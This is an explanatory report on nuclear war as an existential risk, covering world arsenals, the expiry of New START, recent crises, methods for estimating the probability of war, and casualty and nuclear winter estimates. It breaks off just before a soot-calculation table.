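# Nuclear War as an Existential Risk: How Governments Assess It and Why It May Get Less Attention than AI or Pandemics

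## What nuclear existential risk means and where the world stands

A nuclear war is a war in which at least one side explodes nuclear weapons against the other. The only one so far ended in August 1945, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each. Hydrogen bombs, which are hundreds of times more powerful, followed in the 1950s, and many people came to fear that humans could destroy their own civilisation or even their species. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. However, much recent policy work on extreme risks concerns two newer dangers, advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics from pathogens that people have deliberately modified or made. Whether nuclear war now gets too little attention depends on how large the risk is and on what counts as attention.

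### Catastrophic and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to civilisation worldwide, from which recovery may be possible.

If a war between the United States and Russia, together with the famine after it, killed five billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive, it would be a global catastrophe. The death toll alone would not determine whether it was also an existential one. About 3.3 billion people would remain, as many as lived in the mid-1960s, and many of them would live in countries that no warhead had hit. The catastrophe would be existential if their descendants never rebuilt, but not if they had working states, universities and industry again two centuries later.

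A person who calls nuclear war "not existential" may still expect it to kill most people alive. Some laws use "existential" only for extinction, which leaves out a permanent collapse with survivors. The term "global catastrophic risk" covers a very mixed group of dangers. The Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) lists the five that the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, chose for its 2026 report: climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids. Pandemics are not on the list, so the turn towards pandemics and AI is far from universal.

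### Deterrence and its failures

Nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence. They try to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation whose harm to the attacker would outweigh any gain. For deterrence to work, enough weapons must survive a surprise attack for the victim to retaliate, which is one reason several of these states hide missiles on submarines. The attacker must also believe that the victim would retaliate. The attacker's leaders must be able to weigh the likely harm against the gain, which requires accurate information and control of their own forces.

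In his Harvard lecture slides *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) grants that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, but he lists ways one could start anyway. A leader who expects an attack may strike first, and a leader who fears losing his weapons may use them while he still has them. Someone facing defeat in a conventional war may fire one or two warheads, betting that the enemy will back down rather than retaliate. False alarms, accidents, and commanders acting without authority could also start a nuclear war, and these are more likely and more dangerous during a crisis. Bunn describes a sequence from peace to crisis to armed conflict to nuclear use. He thinks the first step is the key one, because any military crisis between nuclear-armed states is dangerous. He sees avoiding crises as mainly a matter of foreign policy and only partly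 of deterrence.

If deterrence fails, the consequences depend heavily on the scale of the war. A single use might mean one warhead on an airfield, a warship or a city. In a regional war, two states with smaller arsenals, such as India and Pakistan, would fire dozens or hundreds. In a full exchange, the United States and Russia would fire thousands of warheads, most of the weapons they have ready. Most of the argument about extinction concerns a full exchange, although in some climate models even a war in South Asia could cool the planet by filling the upper atmosphere with soot. The smaller cases also matter because they could grow, since a leader who fires one warhead can't be sure how the other side will respond.

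### The arsenals in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated) puts the world total at roughly 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes stored warheads that the armed forces could still use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

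| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | about 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

(India's deployed figure is its stockpile minus its reserve.) About 2,100 of the deployed warheads, nearly all American or Russian, are on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

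The number of warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the decline since then came in the 1990s. The total is still shrinking, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda's (2026) chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, puts the rise at about 130. Part of that rise reflects new information about Russian forces rather than new warheads, so a single year's change deserves little weight.

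The Federation, SIPRI and the Ban Monitor all draw on the same handful of researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Official statements provide a partial check. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia's stockpile held about 4,600 warheads, within five per cent of the researchers' estimate of 4,400. Such checks are becoming rarer. Britain stopped publishing the size of its stockpile in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same and ordered an increase in its stockpile.

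### After New START

The United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, signed the New START treaty in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (broadly, long-range) warheads on 700 deployed launchers. The table's figures are higher partly because the researchers count weapons stored at bomber bases. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two countries without a binding cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

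Much of New START had stopped working before it expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States responded in kind. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the central limits informally for one more year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired without a formal answer from Washington. Trump wants a new treaty instead, and his officials want it to address Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing force. China refuses to negotiate until the two larger nuclear powers have made cuts. Russia's foreign minister said in February 2026 that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did.

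No replacement has followed. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported in August that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under present conditions. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already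 agreed on the same principle in 1985. Their negotiators were already at work then, and the two leaders signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles two years later.

The United States and Russia both hold spare warheads that they could now load onto existing missiles and aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could arm its bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to add more warheads to its submarines, realistically 400 to 500. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both sides loaded everything they could, their deployed forces would nearly double, though the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely. The loss of data and regular contact probably raises the chance of a full nuclear exchange more than even a doubling would change its outcome, because planners who cannot see the other side's forces tend to assume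 the worst.

### China's build-up

China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, up from around 600 a year earlier, and describes three large new fields of missile silos. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads to put on them. The Pentagon expects the stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

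That forecast could prove right, but American forecasts of China's arsenal have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 for 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's count for that year. Kristensen and his colleagues can match the Pentagon's present figure to the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon has also reported slower production recently and dropped its earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. Even 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile.

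How China stores its warheads may matter more than how many it has. It keeps nearly all of them apart from their missiles, which makes a hasty or accidental launch much harder. Kristensen and Korda think China may now deploy a few, perhaps up to 34, and it is also developing an early-warning system. If China kept a large force ready to fire, it would join the United States and Russia in being at risk of launching on a false alarm. Semafor reports that the China specialist Tong Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a Chinese belief that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness. More American warheads would probably not weaken that belief.

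### Recent crises

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India began strikes on Pakistani territory. The fighting lasted four days before a ceasefire. Bunn describes it as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that India attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. Of the details of the conflict, this bears most on nuclear risk, because Pakistani officers could not easily have told whether India wanted to ground some aircraft or to disarm their country.

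Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, and supporters of deterrence can fairly argue that fear of nuclear war helped keep the fighting short. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, sees the conflict as a challenge to the logic of deterrence because it broke out even though both countries had nuclear weapons. These views are compatible, since the weapons may have limited a war they failed to prevent. But one case cannot show how close the war came to escalating further.

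Russia's war on Ukraine has tested deterrence in a different way, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons but has nuclear-armed backers. In 2022, according to Bunn, US agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, but Ukraine's army did not get that far. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of the bombers that carry Russia's nuclear cruise missiles, leaving about 60 of some 67, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. Bunn also suspects that the recent wars against Iran have raised the chance that it will have a bomb within ten years, which would make it the tenth nuclear-armed state.

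### What "attention" can mean

Government attention to nuclear risk can mean spending on weapons, working to prevent war, or assessing what a war would do. People who disagree about whether the risk is neglected often have different activities in mind.

Weapons spending is large. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and the new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is about 81 per cent over its original cost projections. Spending on prevention, which includes treaties, inspections, hotlines and the diplomats who maintain them, can shrink while the weapons budget grows. The Federation of American Scientists reports funding cuts at the State Department, at the nonproliferation office of the agency that maintains American warheads, and at the office that coordinates US intelligence. Assessment means estimating how likely a war is, how many people it would kill through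 blast, fire, fallout and hunger, and whether survivors could recover.

Spending on nuclear weapons may make war less likely by discouraging attacks, as defenders of deterrence argue, but it produces no estimate of the consequences if war happens. The people who buy a missile need to know its range, reliability and price, but they don't need to know how many people would starve in Brazil or Nigeria after a nuclear war. So a state can spend tens of billions a year on nuclear forces and have almost no one studying what would happen if deterrence failed. Even the public count of the world's warheads depends on a small team funded by grants from private foundations.

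An assessor estimates the probability of a nuclear war over some period, the deaths it would cause, and the chance that humanity would die out or never recover if it happened. Multiplying the probability of war by the chance of extinction or permanent failure to recover gives the existential risk. With invented numbers, a 10 per cent chance of war this century and a 1 per cent chance of that outcome if war occurs give a risk of one in a thousand. The assessor can then compare this risk with estimates for engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and examine whether governments make such estimates and act on them.

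## Estimating how likely nuclear war is

There has been only one nuclear war, so nobody can calculate the chance of another from a long record of cases, as an insurer can for house fires. Assessors instead count the years since that war ended, study the occasions when another nearly began, model how a false alarm could lead to a launch, or ask people for their judgement. Their central estimates run from about 0.05 per cent a year to more than 2 per cent, partly because assessors consider different kinds of war.

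### The record since 1945

A base rate is how often an event has happened in the past, used as a starting estimate of its probability. By 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear war. Dividing zero wars by 81 years gives an annual risk of zero, which can't be right, because something that hasn't happened yet can still happen. Statisticians avoid this problem by starting with a range of possible probabilities and updating how plausible each one is as evidence arrives.

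Laplace's rule initially treats every annual probability of nuclear war from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. After s wars in n years, the estimated probability for the next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no wars in 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. The Jeffreys prior puts more initial weight on probabilities near 0 and near 100 per cent. Its formula is (s + 0.5)/(n + 1), which gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6 per cent, for the same record. The estimates differ twofold only because their starting assumptions differ.

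Including 1945 would double Laplace's figure, since one war in 82 years gives 2/84, or 2.4 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives a good reason to leave that war out. Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have coerced it by threatening to use them. Japan also could not retaliate in kind, so nuclear deterrence played no part.

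The 81 years without a nuclear war are stronger evidence against a high annual risk than against a low one. If the annual risk had been 3.6 per cent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been only 5 per cent, so higher rates are hard to believe. But an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would probably have produced the same record, and a risk of 0.001 per cent almost certainly would have.

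Both formulas also assume that every year carries the same risk. In 1946 only one country had nuclear weapons, and it had a handful of bombs and no long-range missiles to carry them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and Bunn notes that a world with several rival powers tends to be more prone to war. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that existing AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Safer weapons and decades of practice at managing crises may have reduced the risk. No formula can determine which past years resemble the coming ones, so an assessor has to make that judgement by considering politics and technology.

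Survivorship bias further weakens the record as evidence. If a war had killed everyone in 1983, nobody would be alive to make this calculation, so anyone who makes it will find a history without extinction, however high the risk was.

The effect is partial for wars that leave survivors. Suppose the true risk of a full exchange had been 2 per cent a year, and that such a war would kill 60 per cent of the people who might later ask how likely nuclear war is. The chance of 81 peaceful years would be 19 per cent. But across all the ways history could have gone, about 38 per cent of the people alive to ask would look back on a peaceful record. A peaceful record would then be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. The effect hardly matters for a single warhead or a small regional war, because nearly everyone would survive.

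### From one year to a century

If the annual chance of war is p and never changes, the chance of at least one war in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. Over a century, an annual chance of 1 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance of war, and 0.1 per cent gives 9.5 per cent. The Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares this cumulative risk to that of a frequent flyer who has a 1-in-100 chance of a serious delay on each flight. Over 100 flights, the flyer is much more likely than not to have at least one.

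The formula overstates the danger when the annual figure is uncertain. Holding Laplace's 1.2 per cent fixed for a century gives a 70 per cent chance of war. Laplace's method gives 100/182, or 55 per cent, because it allows that the true rate may be much lower. Each further year without nuclear war would make a lower rate more likely.

### Near misses

Many researchers also look for evidence in the times when nuclear war nearly began. In one report, Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, examined 60 incidents that could have escalated to nuclear war. The incidents below are among the best known.

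In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The two governments reached an agreement within 13 days, though their forces stayed on alert for about 30. During the crisis the US Navy forced a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine to surface. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) notes that the submarine had come close to launching a nuclear torpedo and that President Kennedy did not know this. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) suggests that Vasili Arkhipov, who was aboard, may have single-handedly prevented the attack.

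In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly indicated incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to pass the alarm to his superiors, although protocol required it. In 1995 Russia's early-warning system detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. That alarm reached the country's leaders, who decided not to respond. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, know of no other case in which early-warning data led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear launch.

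Tegmark believes that without people like Arkhipov and Petrov the world might already have had a nuclear war, which would mean that peace has depended partly on who happened to be on duty. Others think the system worked, because people checked the alarms and nobody launched. Even if Petrov had passed the alarm on, his superiors and then the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe it before a launch.

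Counting near misses alone does little to settle how likely nuclear war is. The annual risk from false alarms is the number of serious alarms per year multiplied by the chance that an alarm leads to a launch. Suppose historians know of ten serious alarms in 81 years, none of which led to a launch. Laplace's rule puts the chance of launch per alarm at 1/12, which makes the annual risk about 1.0 per cent. If historians then find ten more such alarms, the number of alarms doubles but the chance of launch per alarm falls to 1/22, so the annual risk rises only to about 1.1 per cent.

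The more important questions are how many barriers remained when each incident ended and whether the next person would have stopped it. By those measures, the submarine incident was probably the most dangerous of the three, because the decision to fire rested with a few exhausted officers who had no contact with Moscow. But a nuclear torpedo fired at a warship might not have led to a missile exchange.

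### A fault tree for false alarms

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures that could each cause the event alone, so engineers add their rates. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen together, so engineers multiply the rate of the first by the probabilities of the others.

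Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. It therefore leaves out deliberate attacks and unauthorised launches. The steps come from American procedure:

1. One type of sensor indicates a missile, and officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. The United States held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983.
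2. A second type of sensor appears to confirm the missile, and officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. In those years there were either none or two a year.
3. The officers have high confidence in the warning and call a Missile Attack Conference, in which the president decides whether to launch. The United States is not known to have ever held one.

The model treats Russian procedure as equivalent. During calm periods, a false alarm has to pass through every step to cause a war. During a crisis it can skip steps, because officers may take a single unexplained alarm seriously if they can't resolve it before leaders run out of time. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved by then is e^(−w/y), where w is the time leaders have to decide and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. As an example with invented times, if alarms took two minutes to resolve on average, leaders with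 ten minutes would face an unresolved alarm 0.7 per cent of the time, and leaders with two minutes would face one 37 per cent of the time. A missile from another continent might allow half an hour at best, while one from a submarine close to the coast might allow effectively none. The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

Some inputs come from data and others are closer to guesses. The chance of a US-Russian crisis in any year is put at 0 to 6 per cent, with 2 per cent the most likely value, which corresponds to one crisis, Cuba, in 50 years. A crisis is assumed to last between 13 and 30 days. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the probability of such a launch is estimated with the same reasoning as Laplace's rule. With one known alarm at the highest level, in 1995, and no launch, the average chance comes out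 at one in three, which mostly reflects how little anyone knows.

The authors ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. In their main version, "Danger Calm", leaders might believe a false alarm even when relations are good. The median risk was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. In "Safe Calm", leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis. The median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

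With the model's average inputs, the two countries spend only about 14 hours a year in crisis, but those hours account for roughly half of the risk in Danger Calm. This fits Bunn's view that avoiding crises matters most.

The absolute figures deserve little trust. The false-alarm data are more than 40 years old, and the American command that runs the system stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. The paper's check on the result is weak, since 37 years without an inadvertent war excludes only risks above about 8 per cent a year. The paper also cites the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1 per cent a year for nuclear war between the two countries from all causes. Its median for false alarms alone is nearly as high, so both estimates could be right only if all other causes together added almost nothing.

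The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating the risk itself. A wrong guess about how readily leaders would launch affects the estimates both with and without a remedy, so it distorts the comparison less than it distorts either estimate. In Danger Calm, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent if one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, and to 0.3 per cent if both did. If both secretly took their forces off alert half the time, the risk would roughly halve.

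### Surveys of experts and forecasters

A survey can cover every way a nuclear war could start, because respondents can weigh whatever they think matters, but nobody can easily check whether they weighed it well.

In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20 per cent, but answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Only 18 answers fell in the most common range, 1 to 9 per cent, and there was an odd second peak at 50 to 59 per cent. Scouras criticises the survey because it did not record the respondents' assumptions or reasoning and did nothing to control bias. Barrett and colleagues suspect that its design pushed the answers up.

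The Lugar survey can also be a poor guide to nuclear war, because 79 per cent of respondents expected terrorists rather than a government to carry out the attack. Removing that share leaves a risk of roughly 0.4 per cent a year for attacks by governments. No attack occurred in the ten years the survey covered, so the respondents who answered 100 per cent were wrong, but this is little evidence for or against the other estimates.

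Some individual forecasts from that period now look less accurate. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of reaching 2026 without such an attack would have been about 1 per cent.

The most careful survey so far is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It asked 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts and superforecasters typically spent nine hours on two surveys and explained their reasoning in writing.

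The median forecast was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent among the public. The middle half of expert forecasts ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of superforecaster forecasts from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. People with high forecasts pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new weapons technology and the weakening of arms control. Those with low forecasts stressed deterrence, better safety mechanisms and how large a war would have to be to kill 10 million people.

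Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events before 2030 would change the forecasts. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 25 per cent and would more than double the forecast of catastrophe if it happened. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people had a 5 per cent chance and would triple the forecast. A deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, would quadruple it. That would raise a 5 per cent forecast to 20 per cent, so a typical expert thinks such a detonation would probably not lead to 10 million deaths.

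The same experts gave a median chance of 1.3 per cent that some country would use a nuclear weapon by 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack. That is about 0.2 per cent a year worldwide, roughly a quarter of the fault tree's median for the United States and Russia alone.

Converting the main estimates to annual rates puts them on one scale:

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
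| Lugar survey, median | Nuclear attack anywhere, including terrorism | 2.2% |
| Laplace's rule | Any nuclear war | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | Any nuclear war | 0.6% |
| Fault tree, Danger Calm median | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% |
| Fault tree, Safe Calm median | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.3% |
| 2024 survey, public | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.5% |
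| 2024 survey, experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.24% |
| 2024 survey, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.05% |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of nuclear war. A single warhead detonated on an airfield would count in the estimate based on Laplace's rule but would fall far short of the threshold of 10 million deaths. The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters is a real disagreement, because both groups answered the same question.

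It is unclear whether the forecasters or the experts are more trustworthy. Most of the evidence that some forecasters are reliably accurate comes from questions that resolve within six months. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become experts on it. In a 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29 per cent that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, and 23 non-experts gave 30 per cent. Debate may not resolve the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader tournament on existential risks in which specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's forecasts during four months of debate.

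The 2024 forecasts also predate the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan and the expiry of New START. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an announcement for an October 2025 Harvard seminar, gives the same medians. Very few of the experts who took part in the forecasts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

The Carnegie Endowment tried a narrower approach in 2024. It gave 36 forecasters and specialists hypothetical crises set in 2029 between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of each step in escalation, from 100 more deaths to a nuclear alert, regional nuclear use and then an attack on an American state. This method avoids guessing how often crises will occur and shows where people disagree. The participants disagreed sharply, including about which routes to escalation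 were most likely and whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear use.

### What officials have believed

Officials have information that outside forecasters lack, and they sometimes have to act on their estimates within days. Soon after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told his aide Ted Sorensen that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, estimated 26 years later that it had been no more than 1 in 100. Scouras thinks the evidence available today could support either figure.

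In 2022, US intelligence estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if a certain condition were met, but sources disagree about what the condition was. Bunn says it concerned Crimea, while the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, says it was Ukrainian forces encircling Russian troops in Kherson. Either way, the estimate was a conditional probability, the chance of one event given another. Suppose, hypothetically, that encirclement had a 20 per cent chance. The chance of nuclear use by that route would then have been 10 per cent. Russian troops withdrew from Kherson that November without being encircled, so nobody knows whether the estimate was accurate.

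Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent. This is compatible with the intelligence estimate, which was for the use of smaller battlefield nuclear weapons after a particular defeat.

The intelligence estimate appears to have affected policy. After a briefing on it, President Biden spoke of "Armageddon", and his government began warning Moscow about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said the United States had been reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly because of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons. He said that even a rise in that chance "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious.

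### Whether any number is defensible

Scouras doubts the validity of all these estimates because they differ so widely and rest on intuition or very simple analysis. He notes that personal estimates tend to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent, which suggests that people can't make fine distinctions on this question. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

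Forecasters normally improve by comparing their predictions with what happens. The Carnegie Endowment points out that doing this for nuclear use would require many uses and near misses. Treating every possible outcome as equally likely doesn't help either. Peter and Josh, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, observe that if the list of outcomes includes many ways for a war to stay limited, a large war looks improbable simply because of how the list is written.

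These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but people can also misread estimates given in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs gave it a 30 per cent chance of success, then told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took that as favourable. Williams and colleagues also cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets to show how close the world is to catastrophe, doesn't use probabilities. But nobody has defined its scale, so it is unclear whether ten minutes to midnight means half the danger of five.

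Decisions about nuclear risk also depend on a probability, even if officials refuse to state one. Suppose that a government rejects a measure costing $1 billion a year that would halve the risk of a war doing $100 trillion of damage. On cost alone, that makes sense only if the annual risk is below 1 in 50,000. Officials might instead doubt that the measure would work, which can be a serious objection. Scouras argues that nobody knows whether some proposals, such as smaller arsenals, would raise or lower the overall risk. Stating a probability would make it clear that the disagreement is about the measure rather than the likelihood of war.

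Giving a range of probabilities for a defined event meets most of these objections. For a war that kills more than 10 million people, the survey medians range from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year. If those rates held for a century, the chance of such a war would be between 5 and 39 per cent. The superforecasters' figure is the lowest in the table, but it is still about 25 times the 1 in 50,000 that would justify the government's refusal.

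## Estimating how many people a nuclear war would kill

A nuclear war would kill people quickly through blast, burns and radiation, and might then kill many more through hunger. In one widely cited study, the estimates for a war between the United States and Russia are 360 million direct deaths and more than five billion deaths from famine. The estimate of direct deaths is based on well-understood physics and a list of targets. The famine estimate depends on a longer chain of events, and scientists understand some of the steps well but can only guess at others. Burning cities would have to produce a great deal of soot, and the soot would have to rise into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would then block sunlight and cool the planet for years, crops would fail, and countries with food would stop exporting it.

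### Blast, burns and fallout

A nuclear explosion first gives off intense heat. A one-megaton weapon, equal to a million tonnes of TNT, releases nearly all of this heat in about ten seconds and can burn skin 12 miles away. A blast wave follows. Wooden buildings collapse when it adds about 5 pounds per square inch to normal air pressure, and 10 to 12 pounds destroys most buildings. These figures come from the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which a committee of scientists wrote at the request of the US Congress.

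To estimate direct deaths, researchers count the people inside the area of destruction around each target. The physics is fairly reliable, although hills and tall buildings shield some areas, but the choice of targets is mostly guesswork. In their 2022 study of famine after nuclear war, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimate 27 million direct deaths from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons used on Indian and Pakistani cities, or 270,000 per weapon. For 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons used mainly by the United States and Russia, they estimate 360 million, or about 82,000 per weapon. The larger weapons kill fewer people each, probably because the most crowded targets run out. A war fought mainly against missile silos and remote airfields would kill far fewer people through blast and burns.

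Such a war could still kill many people through fallout, the radioactive debris that falls back to the ground after an explosion. An explosion high in the air produces little local fallout. An explosion at or near the surface, which an attack on a silo would require, sucks up soil and rubble, and most of this debris lands downwind within a day. Its radiation drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth as strong as after one hour. The number of deaths would depend on the wind and on whether people could stay indoors for several days. Xia and colleagues' figures do not include fallout.

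### The first nuclear winter study

Nuclear winter is global cooling caused when soot from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight. In 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first climate model of it in a study that became known as TTAPS, after their initials.

TTAPS estimated that fires in a nuclear war would produce about 225 teragrams (Tg) of smoke, or 225 million tonnes. About 70 Tg of this would be soot, the black carbon that absorbs sunlight most strongly. The National Academies list the inputs. TTAPS assumed that fires would cover 12,000 square kilometres of city centres, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre. All of that fuel would burn and 1.1 per cent of its mass would become smoke, producing about 13 Tg. Fires would also cover 230,000 square kilometres of other urban areas, with 30 kilograms of fuel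 per square metre. Half of that fuel would burn and 3.4 per cent of the burned mass would become smoke, adding about 117 Tg. The rest of the smoke would come from forests and stores of oil and gas.

In that calculation, only about 3.5 Tg of the soot from urban fires went directly into the stratosphere. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) describes later research that improved on it. In 1985, Robert Malone and colleagues found that sunlight would heat dark smoke enough to lift it out of the lower atmosphere before rain removed it. TTAPS had also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, which could not represent winds or the warmth of the oceans. Three-dimensional models represented these better and still found that the continents would cool sharply.

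Turco (1986) could already review several major follow-up studies in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that research in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the view that a superpower war would cause catastrophic cooling. Interest faded with the end of the Cold War but revived in 2007, when some of the same scientists began to study wars between smaller nuclear powers.

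### Calculating the soot

Current estimates multiply six factors:

soot in the stratosphere = detonations × area burned by each × fuel per unit of area × fraction of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel burned × fraction of soot reaching the stratosphere

The table applies this to a war between India and Pakistan. Every value comes from published work, but the high column uses assumptions typical of studies that find severe cooling, and the low column uses much lower values.

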